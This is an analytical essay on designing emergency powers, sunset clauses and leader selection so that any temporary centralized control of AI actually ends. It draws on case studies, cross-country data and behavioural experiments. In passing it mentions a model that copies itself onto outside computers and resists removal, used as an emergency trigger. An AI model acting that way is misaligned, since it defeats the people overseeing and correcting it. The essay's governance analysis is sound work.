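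Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, reject Ackerman's separate set of rules for emergencies because they think the ordinary constitution should govern those too. Ackerman answered in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that without a bounded emergency regime, presidents will claim wartime powers, and a war on terrorism has no obvious end. Adrian Vermeule's *Self-Defeating Proposals* raises an objection that is probably more damaging. If legislators panic as badly as Ackerman fears, they will also panic when they vote on his safeguards, and they can repeal or weaken an ordinary statute. A constitutional amendment would be harder to repeal, but also much harder to pass. A president might also let one emergency lapse and declare a slightly different one the next day, so the statute would need a rule against doing so.

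Rising majorities fit AI less well than terrorism because they suit an emergency that is most severe at the start and then fades. The acute risk period for AI could last for years and get worse as AI improves. After seven months, a rival country or company that wanted the controls gone would need to win over only 21 legislators out of 100. A designer could lengthen the steps to a year each, or require the rising majorities only for the most dangerous powers, such as sole control of the strongest model. For example, the project might keep its safety inspectors with a simple majority but lose its monopoly unless 80% of legislators voted to renew it. This would weaken the project gradually, which is better than forcing legislators to choose every two months between full control and none.

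### When governments go around the clause

A strict emergency clause is not much use if the government has an easier route to the same power. South Africa never declared an emergency under section 37 during the COVID-19 pandemic. For two years it instead used a disaster-management statute that let a minister renew the state of disaster month by month. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that 99 governments had declared emergencies over the virus by May 10, 2020, but that some governments used executive decrees instead. Argentina's president issued around 50 decrees without declaring an emergency. India locked down the whole country by decree without involving its parliament. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a broader pattern there of presidential orders that amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

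Other governments break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to violate their constitutions. More surprisingly, violations were also more likely where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. Each extra approval is one more rule to break, so this doesn't prove that second chambers do harm, but it does suggest that adding vetoes has a drawback, because a government that cannot get approval in time may act without it.

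### What the cross-country studies found

Bjørnskov and Voigt score each emergency constitution from 0 to 1 on six features. Three concern how easy it is to declare an emergency, and three concern the powers the executive then gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31. The text of an emergency clause is therefore a poor guide to the kind of government that will use it.

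*Emergencies* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) found that natural disasters killed more people where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power. The study used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. It counted only disasters that affected at least one citizen in a thousand, and it adjusted for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government. The main estimate implies about 16% more deaths for a typical (one standard deviation) difference in those powers. The power to suspend rights seemed to account for most of the result, while the overall ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference.

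Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves. Rafael Trujillo, for example, used a hurricane in 1930 to seize bank accounts and impose martial law in the Dominican Republic, and he ruled for decades. But if misuse of emergency powers caused the extra deaths, the effect should be stronger when the government had actually declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference, though their estimate was too imprecise to refute the explanation. Countries that write broad powers into their constitutions may also differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier. I take the study as decent evidence against the claim that broad powers save lives, and as weaker evidence that such powers cause deaths.

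Research on terrorism shows a similar pattern. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found that emergencies in 79 countries generally brought much more government repression, and that countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks. Their book also reports that countries take longer to return to their earlier condition when the emergency gives the executive more power to gain. This last finding is the most relevant to temporary centralization, since whoever held control of AI would gain more power than any government in their data.

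Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The comparison accounted for factors including economic development and inequality. They used democracy ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which relies on thousands of country experts. These ratings showed 54 cases of substantial decline or collapse, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). When a state of emergency coincided with a significant decline, the democracy eventually collapsed 86% of the time.

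The 75% increase is relative. If a democracy's chance of starting to erode were 2% a year, it would rise to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting harm. The estimate is also somewhat fragile. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first edition of the same paper, put it at 59%. There, Lührmann and Rooney compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a serious illness and can also make the patient worse.

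These correlations don't show whether emergency powers themselves weaken democracy. A leader who already wants to rule alone will look for a reason to declare an emergency, so the declaration may show his intentions more than it adds to his power. President Erdoğan of Turkey jailed more than 40,000 people under the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016, but he might have found another way to jail many of them. The threat that prompts an emergency can also weaken democracy. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism undermines democracy mostly by building up a repressive state and making politics more populist, rather than through emergency powers. Isolating the effect of emergency clauses would require assigning them to countries at random.

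All of these governments also depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. The studies therefore provide little evidence about a holder of emergency power whose AI can replace those people, and they probably understate the risk.

### A proposal for AI emergencies

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed that American states limit emergency powers over AI. Many state emergency statutes were written with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. They often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and they let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Cato wants legislatures to narrow these statutes before a governor is tempted to use them on AI. Several states waited until the pandemic to limit their governors' emergency powers. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped declarations at 21 days in 2021,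 after a year of partisan fighting over how their governor had used his powers.

Under the proposal, a governor would need objective, verifiable findings before declaring an AI emergency. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would an AI company's warning without independent review. The findings might come from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved, and might concern a specific kind of incident, such as AI disrupting the power grid. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short window, such as 14 days. If ratified, it would run for a fixed period, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list the powers available in an AI emergency and leave out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

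The technical body is the weakest part. Cato asks that it be independent of the company, but it should be at least as independent of the governor, who is asking for more power. A trigger based on incidents may also come too late. People who want to centralize AI want to do it before a catastrophe, so they would need a trigger based on what a model can do, such as a test showing that it can copy itself onto outside computers and resist removal. Whoever designed and ran that test would have considerable influence over when the emergency began.

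Critics could object that an emergency leaves no time for these limits. Cato replies that none of its reforms would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a genuine crisis. That is right about ratification and expiry, which come later, but less convincing about the trigger, because a governor who must wait for a technical finding would spend those hours waiting. The law could let the governor act for 48 hours on reasonable suspicion, but only in ways that are easy to undo, such as ordering a data center to disconnect a model from the internet.

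Cato's limits would rule out temporary centralization, since a governor who cannot commandeer property cannot take over an AI company. Even a more permissive state law would have limited reach, although California's governor could affect several of the leading developers. A national project would need federal authority, and the Civitas Institute argues that existing emergency laws, including the Defense Production Act, do not even let the president require vetting of AI models before release. It cites the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. Lawful centralization would therefore probably require new powers from Congress, and the best opportunity to attach conditions to those powers is when Congress grants them.

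The list of powers would then matter more than the 14-day limit. Some steps are easy to reverse, such as pausing a training run, inspecting a data center or ordering a company to disclose what its models can do. Others would have effects that outlast any expiry date. If the holder of the emergency power may copy a company's model weights on the first day, it will still have them when the legislature refuses to ratify the emergency two weeks later. It could also have hired the company's engineers and retrained the model to obey the holder's staff. A designer should keep such steps off the list until the legislature has voted, and should require the holder to leave the original weights, computers and staff where they are for as long as the project can work that way.

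## Setting an expiry date in law

Legislatures usually limit how long a power lasts with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Opponents of an American law that has no sunset clause need a majority in both chambers and the president's signature to repeal it, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters need the majorities and the signature to renew it, and either chamber can end the power by doing nothing. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, notes that temporary laws make up a significant part of Congress's work.

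In practice, supporters often find it easy to renew a temporary power. The staff and the budget already exist, and a legislator who lets the power lapse risks being blamed for the next attack. The agency that uses the power also has most of the evidence about whether it works. Kysar (2011) doubts advocates' claim that temporary laws give legislators better information or more flexibility. The expiry date can even be the reason the power exists, because legislators who would reject a permanent law may accept one they expect to review in four years.

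*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* offers a way to predict which temporary laws will expire. In its model, renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent law that would apply if the temporary one expired. If they find the permanent law intolerable, they will renew the temporary one, however disappointing it has been.

### American surveillance powers

The USA PATRIOT Act became law on October 26, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Senate passed it 98–1 and the House 357–66. Sixteen of its surveillance sections had an expiry date at the end of 2005, partly because Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House, had pressed for one. In March 2006 Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent. It kept expiry dates on the other two, which covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. It also kept one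 on a later power to watch "lone wolf" suspects with no known ties to a foreign group. Congress extended these three powers six times between 2009 and 2019.

During several of those renewals, the National Security Agency was using the business-records section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013. At the 2015 deadline, Congress ended the bulk collection as a condition of renewal. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* similarly describes sunset reviews of state agencies as a bargaining tool that makes a legislature's veto credible. So a sunset clause can do some good even if the power never expires.

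The three powers lapsed on March 15, 2020, although both chambers wanted to keep them. The House had voted 278–136 for one version. In May the Senate voted 80–16 for another, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the bill. The lapse had fairly little effect on the agencies, because the National Security Agency had already given up its phone-records program and the FBI could still use the lapsed powers in investigations it had opened before the deadline.

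Intelligence agencies value Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act much more. It lets them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date. The Senate renewed it 73–23 in 2012, 65–34 in 2018 and 60–34 in 2024, when Congress set a new deadline of April 20, 2026.

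Three days before that deadline, the House rejected a five-year renewal and blocked an 18-month one in the same night (Kim, 2026, *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law*). Congress then moved the deadline to April 30. On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235–191, but its leaders had won votes by attaching an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept (KIOS, 2026, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*). Congress extended the deadline by another 45 days, with a House vote of 261–111 (KIOS, 2026, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*). On June 11 the House rejected a further extension by 198–218, and Section 702 expired the next day. Democrats had refused to support the extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official, was acting director of national intelligence (IBTimes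 UK, *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*).

The surveillance continued after the law lapsed because orders issued under it stay in force until their own expiry dates, and a secret court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). That approval ends on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that in November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. The Congressional Research Service also reports that in June two Senate committee chairmen had asked the administration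 to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

A transition rule like this could defeat a sunset clause for AI. Under Section 702, a court had to approve the order and could approve it for at most one year. If an AI statute had the same rule without those limits, the holder could sign a ten-year order on the statute's last day.

Congress also lacked the evidence it needed to judge Section 702. In its March ruling, the court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records the law requires. IBTimes UK reports that eight days later, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. The FBI also counted 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government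 Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that these counts never included searches made with the filters. The law required the administration to publish the ruling or a summary by September 13, but in late October two senators complained that it had done neither. While the ruling stays secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop in searches is real.

Renewal can also expand a power. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the 2024 renewal let the government demand help from a far wider range of companies, although the same law tightened the FBI's search rules. Supporters now want to attach the next renewal to a larger bill, possibly the annual defense bill. Members who want a warrant requirement would then have to vote against the whole bill to oppose the renewal.

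### Temporary powers that became ordinary law

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people in November 1974. It let police hold a suspect for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The act would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it, then replaced it with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, which it renewed every year. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the first act, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn that it would still be law nearly two decades on. The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the temporary provisions with permanent ones, leaving out the exclusion orders but keeping detention for up to seven days.

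France reached the same result in less than two years. President Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, while gunmen were still attacking Paris. A declaration lapses after 12 days unless parliament extends it. The National Assembly voted 551–6 for the first extension, and parliament passed five more. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency again.

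The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, two days after a new statute put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The statute let officials confine a suspect to a town, close a mosque or, with a judge's approval, search a home. Several of these powers were set to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

Both countries required legislators to vote on the powers repeatedly, and both kept them. The votes had some effect, because the permanent versions were narrower in places. But neither parliament restored the law as it was before the attacks. An AI project's founders might likewise end it on time as promised, while passing most of its powers to a permanent successor.

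### The National Emergencies Act

In the 1970s Congress discovered that four old national emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933. It passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to prevent this from happening again. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled out this procedure in 1983. Since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency on the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him (The Preamble, *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*).

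Emergencies expire under the act's sunset clause unless they are renewed, but the president can renew them alone. In the 2024 notice renewing the September 11 emergency, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, the president's stated reason is that "the terrorist threat continues." The Preamble counts 48 open emergencies. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iran was holding American hostages. Iran released them in January 1981 (Little 2025), but every president since has renewed the emergency.

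The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) gives the history of each declaration. Of 89 declarations up to July 2025, at least 45 were still in force in June 2026. If each anniversary that an emergency passed counts as one renewal, there have been roughly 800. Only five emergencies clearly or apparently lapsed because no president renewed them, and at least one of those already had a replacement. Presidents revoked about thirty others, and Congress ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, a month before President Biden had planned to end it.

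The annual deadline therefore had almost no effect, and it can even pass apparently unnoticed. In 2018, one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months because the renewal notice came late, and the president then renewed it as if it were still in force.

### Laws that did expire

In September 1994 Congress banned many semiautomatic rifles, known as assault weapons, for ten years. The House had approved the ban by only 216–214, so the time limit may well have won the deciding votes. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to add a renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then defeated the bill 90–8. The House never voted on a renewal, and the ban expired on September 13, 2004, although President Bush had said he would sign an extension.

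No agency depended on the ban for its daily work, and gun owners had an organized lobby that wanted it gone. The case also fits the model in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* well, because permanent law allowed people to buy the rifles once the ban expired, and House leaders were content with that.

Britain's Coronavirus Act became law in March 2020 with a two-year limit and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. The Commons voted to keep the Act's temporary powers by 330–24 in September 2020 and by 484–76 the following March. Ministers gave up some of the powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. The expiry was real, but the government lost little by it because it had imposed its lockdowns mainly under a permanent public health law from 1984.

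Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 has more demanding terms. A public order emergency lasts at most 30 days unless extended. The government must quickly ask both chambers to confirm it, and either chamber can end it. An inquiry must follow. The government first used the act on February 14, 2022, against truckers who were blockading central Ottawa and several border crossings. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency 185–151 on February 21. Prime Minister Trudeau revoked it two days later, when the streets were clear and the Senate was still debating.

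It is hard to know how much credit the act deserves. The blockades were over, so the government had little reason to keep the powers. But it also faced a skeptical Senate and an inquiry at which the prime minister would have to testify. The inquiry found that he had met the legal test for an emergency, but a federal judge later ruled otherwise.

### How many renewals a power survives

If a power has a probability p of being renewed each time it is due to expire, and each decision is independent, the probability that it is renewed n times in a row is pⁿ. At p = 0.9, the probability of five renewals in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the average number of renewals before one fails is p/(1 − p), or nine. Including its first term, the power would then last ten years on average with yearly renewals and fifty years with renewals every five years.

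| Chance of each renewal | Chance of surviving five | Average number of renewals before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 99 |

The last row is closest to the National Emergencies Act. If the chance of renewal were 90% each year, the 1979 Iran emergency would have had less than a 1% chance of lasting through its first 46 renewals.

Real renewal votes aren't independent. If the same party governs throughout, or the same agency writes every briefing, five votes may amount to little more than one decision, and the chance of renewal at all five rises from 0.59 towards 0.9. More frequent votes help only if something that could affect the result can change between them.

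Requiring a larger majority for renewal can, in theory, make repeated renewal much less likely. Suppose that support for renewal averages 57% of the chamber and varies from vote to vote along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Support then exceeds 50% about 90% of the time, 55% about 64% of the time, and 60% only about 29% of the time. The chance of surviving five renewals falls from 0.59 with a 50% threshold to about 0.11 with a 55% threshold and about 0.002 with a 60% threshold.

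The actual votes are less encouraging, because a fixed supermajority mainly stops powers that are already controversial. Section 702 won more than 60% of the votes cast in both chambers in 2012, 2018 and 2024, so a 60% rule would not have stopped it before 2026. France's first extension would have passed almost any threshold. Canada's emergency won 55% of the votes cast and would have failed. This pattern is one argument for Ackerman's rising majorities. For the National Emergencies Act, requiring a simple majority to continue an emergency would be enough of a change. If both chambers had needed to approve continuations, Trump's border emergency would have ended in 2019.

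Requiring new evidence before each renewal can make a power less likely to last. Suppose the legislature may vote only if an independent reviewer certifies that the danger continues, which happens 70% of the time. If the legislature then votes to renew 90% of the time, the power has a 63% chance of surviving each renewal and about a 10% chance of surviving five. If the reviewer sees only what the holder of the power provides and always certifies, the chance of surviving five returns to 59%, the same as without a reviewer. The Section 702 dispute suggests that the reviewer needs direct access to the records and the right to publish before the vote.

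### What real expiry seems to require

These cases are too few and too different to prove what causes a power to expire. But apart from the handful of national emergencies that no president renewed, powers in these cases expired on schedule only where someone other than the holder had to act to keep them. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which covers American states, similarly finds that sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice rather than a habit.

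That condition isn't enough, since the British and French parliaments also had to act, and did. The bigger difference seems to be what legislators expected to happen after the deadline. The House leaders of 2004 liked the older gun law, British ministers in 2022 still had their public health powers, and Canada's streets were clear. British and French legislators feared another bombing under the old rules, so they wrote new permanent rules before they let the temporary ones end.

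This problem is acute for temporary centralization of AI. If every company may race to build superintelligence again once the project ends, legislators will fear expiry and will probably renew whatever the holder asks for. The founding statute should therefore specify what replaces the project. For example, a licensing system with outside inspections and a limit on the computing power any developer may use could take effect automatically on the expiry date. The licensing system would itself be a permanent power over AI, and could grow. But it would leave several developers in existence, and legislators who trusted it would feel able to let the project lapse.

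The statute should also end the holder's orders, contracts and funding on the day the holder's authority expires. Otherwise, an order issued in March could remain in force after the authority expired in June. Separate expiry dates for the inspections and the monopoly would let legislators keep one without the other. Requiring a separate bill for renewal would be worthwhile, though a later legislature could repeal that requirement.

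Even then, expiry would change only the law. *After the sunset* argues that a temporary law continues to affect people's behavior after it ends. A project that had absorbed its rivals' engineers and computers would also remain dominant after its authority lapsed. A holder whose AI had replaced most of its staff might keep using its powers after they expired, unless someone was still willing and able to stop it.

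## Choosing people who will give power up

When temporary power legally expires, the person holding it still has to leave. Some refuse because having power has changed them. Others wanted power all along and got it because they tried harder than anyone else. Still others would gladly retire but expect prison or worse if they do. An outsider watching a president refuse to leave office usually can't tell which explanation is right, since all three predict the same behavior, but each calls for a different remedy. Short terms help if power changes people, better selection helps if the wrong people seek it, and a guarantee of safety helps if leaving is dangerous.

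Experiments can partly separate these explanations, because the experimenter decides who gets power and can make giving it up perfectly safe.

### What people pay to stay in charge

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested whether people would give up control when doing so earned them more money. Their 504 participants were mostly students in Zurich. In each round, the earnings of a boss and a subordinate depended on which of 36 cards was played. The boss had the right to choose the card, but could hand that right to the subordinate at the start of the round. One card paid the boss best, another paid the subordinate best, a safe card lay face up, and the rest paid nothing. Each player could spend points for a better chance of seeing what all the cards were worth.

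In two versions of the game, the boss earned 40 points from her own best card and 35 from the subordinate's, so she lost little by handing over the choice, and doing so gave the subordinate a good reason to search. A boss who cared only about money would have handed it over every time. Actual bosses did so in 35.5% of rounds in one version and 42.7% in the other, although those who gave up control earned 30.4% and 44.5% more than those who kept it. In the version where delegating paid best, 40% of bosses never delegated. They predicted fairly accurately how hard the subordinates would work, so pessimism doesn't explain their choices.

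Fehr and colleagues think the bosses hated being overruled. Some bosses gave up control, saw all the cards, and then had to watch the subordinate pick one that was wrong from the boss's point of view. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than bosses who had seen no cards, even though both groups had earned the same from the chosen card. Bosses also delegated more in a version where they never saw the cards after giving up control. A holder who hands over an AI project may spend years in the more painful position, well informed and watching other people make what look like mistakes.

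Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this preference in money in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They first found the point where each participant was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. At that point, each option was a gamble with known odds and payoffs. Later they asked the participant to value the same two gambles with no decision attached. Most people valued the gamble from delegating more highly, so they must have been giving up money to stay in control. The difference averaged about 17%.

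A preference of that size has only a small effect. If the holder in the earlier worked example valued keeping power at 117 instead of 100, it would keep power whenever the chance of removal was below about 27%, up from 23%. The preference would have to be many times stronger than in Zurich to matter as much as whether anyone could still remove the holder.

### Whether power corrupts

Power could also make people treat others worse. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave Swiss business students real money to divide. In the first experiment, they randomly made 162 of 478 students leaders. A greedy choice earned the leader 50 extra points and cost the followers 60. Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of choosing greedily. The estimate was 78% for leaders with three followers and a fourth option,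 which paid them 150 points and cost the followers 180.

In the second experiment, which had 168 leaders, everyone first said what a responsible leader should do. Fewer than 4% endorsed the greedy choice. Some leaders then received more followers and later the fourth option, while the rest kept one follower and three options. Among leaders who had rejected the greedy choice beforehand, 46.8% of those with little power never took it over the next ten rounds, compared with 19.4% of those with more power.

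Students who scored high on a personality test for honesty made fewer greedy choices at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to choose a power holder for their integrity. Leaders with more testosterone reacted more strongly to power. Mead (2018), who also studied testosterone and power, notes that not everyone misuses a powerful position. But screening candidates by hormone level would not solve the problem, because power also made low-testosterone leaders greedier, though by a little under half as much as high-testosterone leaders.

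Power may not have changed these students. A leader with one follower took 60 points from one person, while a leader with three took 20 from each, which is easier on the conscience. The fourth option offered more money. Someone whose values hadn't changed might still take more when the prize is bigger and each victim loses less. If that explains the results, a designer would do better to remove the most tempting options than to look for someone who can resist them.

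A better-known theory, from the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues, holds that power makes people chase rewards and overlook other people. The most famous evidence for it is an experiment that Adam Galinsky and colleagues published in 2006. In it, 57 students wrote about a time when they had power over somebody, or when somebody had power over them, then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. A third of those who remembered having power drew an E that looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others.

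The result has not held up well. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one attempt, which found no evidence that power affects whether people take another's point of view. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the test in person and online. They got an overall odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 means no effect, and the plausible range ran from 0.55 to 1.33. The standard method may not even make people feel powerful. It failed to do so in the first two of the three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*

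Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, reply that the effect depends on how easily people can recall having had power. They may be right, but these studies deserve little weight here because remembering power is a poor substitute for having it. The same caution applies to an experiment by Galinsky (2003), in *From Power to Action*, which found that thinking about power made people readier to act, whether the action helped or hurt others. If real power works that way, it frees people to do what they already wanted to do, which makes choosing the right person more important.

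### From students to heads of state

A 21-year-old student taking an extra 50 points in an experiment is in a very different position from a general with an army. The students got their power at random and held it for about an hour, while most heads of state spent decades trying to get theirs, so the experiments probably understate how much real leaders want to stay in power. But the students also acted anonymously and nobody could punish them, whereas a president has to worry about voters, courts and a reputation. The experiments may therefore overstate how badly a closely watched leader would behave. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

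The experiments are more useful as evidence about ordinary people. A large share of students picked at random paid to keep control or broke a rule they had just endorsed. A selection process that excludes only the unusually ambitious will therefore still admit many people who would find power hard to give up.

Evidence on who seeks power is thinner. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that students in Bangalore who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. In Denmark, where public servants have few chances to take bribes, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that the more honest students preferred public service. Who applies seems to depend on what the job offers. If the head of an AI project gets a fortune in shares and private use of the strongest AI in the world, people who want those things will apply.

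### The promises of coup leaders

Officers who overthrow an elected government now usually say they will hold elections soon. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls these takeovers promissory coups and finds that their share of successful coups rose from 35% before 1990 to 85% afterwards. They are probably the closest historical match to temporary centralization, because in both, someone takes sole control in the name of an emergency and says the arrangement is temporary.

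Twelve promissory coups succeeded in democracies between 1990 and 2012. Haiti's generals never held the promised election, and foreign troops had to bring back the elected president. The other regimes held one, after five months in Honduras and after more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. Coup leaders or their favored candidates won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable. Fiji's Frank Bainimarama, for example, ruled by decree for more than seven years and then won 59% of the vote. Of these countries, only Lesotho later became substantially freer.

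Some armies kept their promise to restore democracy but later seized power again. Bermeo's *Supplemental List of Coded Coups* classes Burma's 1958 coup as promissory. The army held an election in 1960 and handed power to the winner, but it staged another coup in 1962, this time without promising to restore democracy. Thailand's generals took over in 2006, allowed a free election in 2007 that their opponents won, and staged another coup in 2014. Both armies still had the means to seize power after they handed back the government. A holder that returned its legal authority but kept its computers and model weights would be in the same position.

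Marinov and Goemans (2014) are more hopeful. In *Coups and Democracy*, they find that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), which discusses an earlier version of their paper, reports that two-thirds of the countries with coups after 1991 held competitive elections within five years. This is compatible with Bermeo's findings, because Bermeo looks only at coups against democracies and asks whether the country regained the freedom it had lost, while Marinov and Goemans ask whether a competitive election followed.

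They attribute the change to outside pressure, because the countries that relied most on Western aid were the first to hold elections after their coups. *Putsch for Democracy*, their 2008 draft, called this pressure an "electoral norm" that bound successful plotters. This norm seems to have bound them much less since 2020.

| Country and coup | Election promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
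| Mali, August 2020 | February 2022, later February 2024 | A law of July 2025 gave General Assimi Goïta five years in office, renewable without an election |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | After a one-year emergency, later August 2023 | The army's party won an election held in stages from December 2025 to January 2026, and parliament made General Min Aung Hlaing president |
| Guinea, September 2021 | End of 2024 | General Mamadi Doumbouya won an election in December 2025 with about 87% of the vote |
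| Burkina Faso, January and September 2022 | July 2024 | A charter of May 2024 added five years and let Captain Ibrahim Traoré run in any later election |
| Niger, July 2023 | Within three years | General Abdourahamane Tiani took office in March 2025 for a renewable five-year term |
| Gabon, August 2023 | August 2025 | General Brice Oligui Nguema won an election in April 2025 with about 95% of the vote |

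None of these promises put anyone from outside the ruling group in power. Gabon's general held his promised election four months before his own deadline, and he could stay in office without breaking his word because he had never promised to leave. Guinea's transitional charter did bar the junta's leader from running, but voters then approved a new constitution, written under his rule, that left out the bar. A promise to give up power should therefore specify who may not hold it afterwards, and the current holder should have no way to amend that promise.

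The governments trying to enforce these dates also lost much of their leverage. The Economic Community of West African States, a regional bloc, negotiated election dates with Mali and Burkina Faso and imposed sanctions on Mali when it missed one. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger turned to Russia for military help and left the bloc in January 2025. An AI project that could supply its own weapons and income would need foreign partners even less.

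### Presidents who reach their term limits

Elected presidents have a better record than coup leaders. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, tracked 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. Democracy Chronicles' *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints* quotes three of the researchers as saying that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and that two-thirds of those attempts succeeded. So about 22% overstayed and 78% left.

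Most of the leaders who evaded term limits used legal methods. Rwanda's Paul Kagame had the constitution amended, and Bolivia's Evo Morales got a friendly court to reinterpret his country's constitution. Vladimir Putin left the Russian presidency in 2008 to a successor he could control and took it back four years later. Anyone designing a promise to return control of AI should expect all of these methods, including a handover to a nominally independent body full of the holder's own people.

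Courts mostly approved presidents' attempts to get around term limits, according to Versteeg and colleagues, who suggest that broad popular resistance may protect the limits better. When President Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso tried to remove his term limit in 2014, after 27 years in power, crowds set fire to the parliament building and he fled. Colombia's Constitutional Court was an exception. President Álvaro Uribe had won the right to a second term through a constitutional amendment, but in 2010 the court refused to let him seek a third, and he left office.

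These figures suggest that many people give up power when rules require it and rivals and the public expect it. They can't show how many would have done so without that pressure.

### What happens to leaders who leave

Of the reasons people stay in power, fear may be the easiest to address. Archigos, a dataset built by Hein Goemans, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Giacomo Chiozza, records how national leaders since 1875 lost office and what happened to them soon afterwards. Fewer than one in ten of those who left by regular means, such as losing an election or resigning, ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with roughly four in five of those removed by force.

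These figures make leaving quietly look safer than it would be for the rulers who most need persuading. Many of the regular departures happened in settled democracies, and rulers who expect punishment rarely resign.

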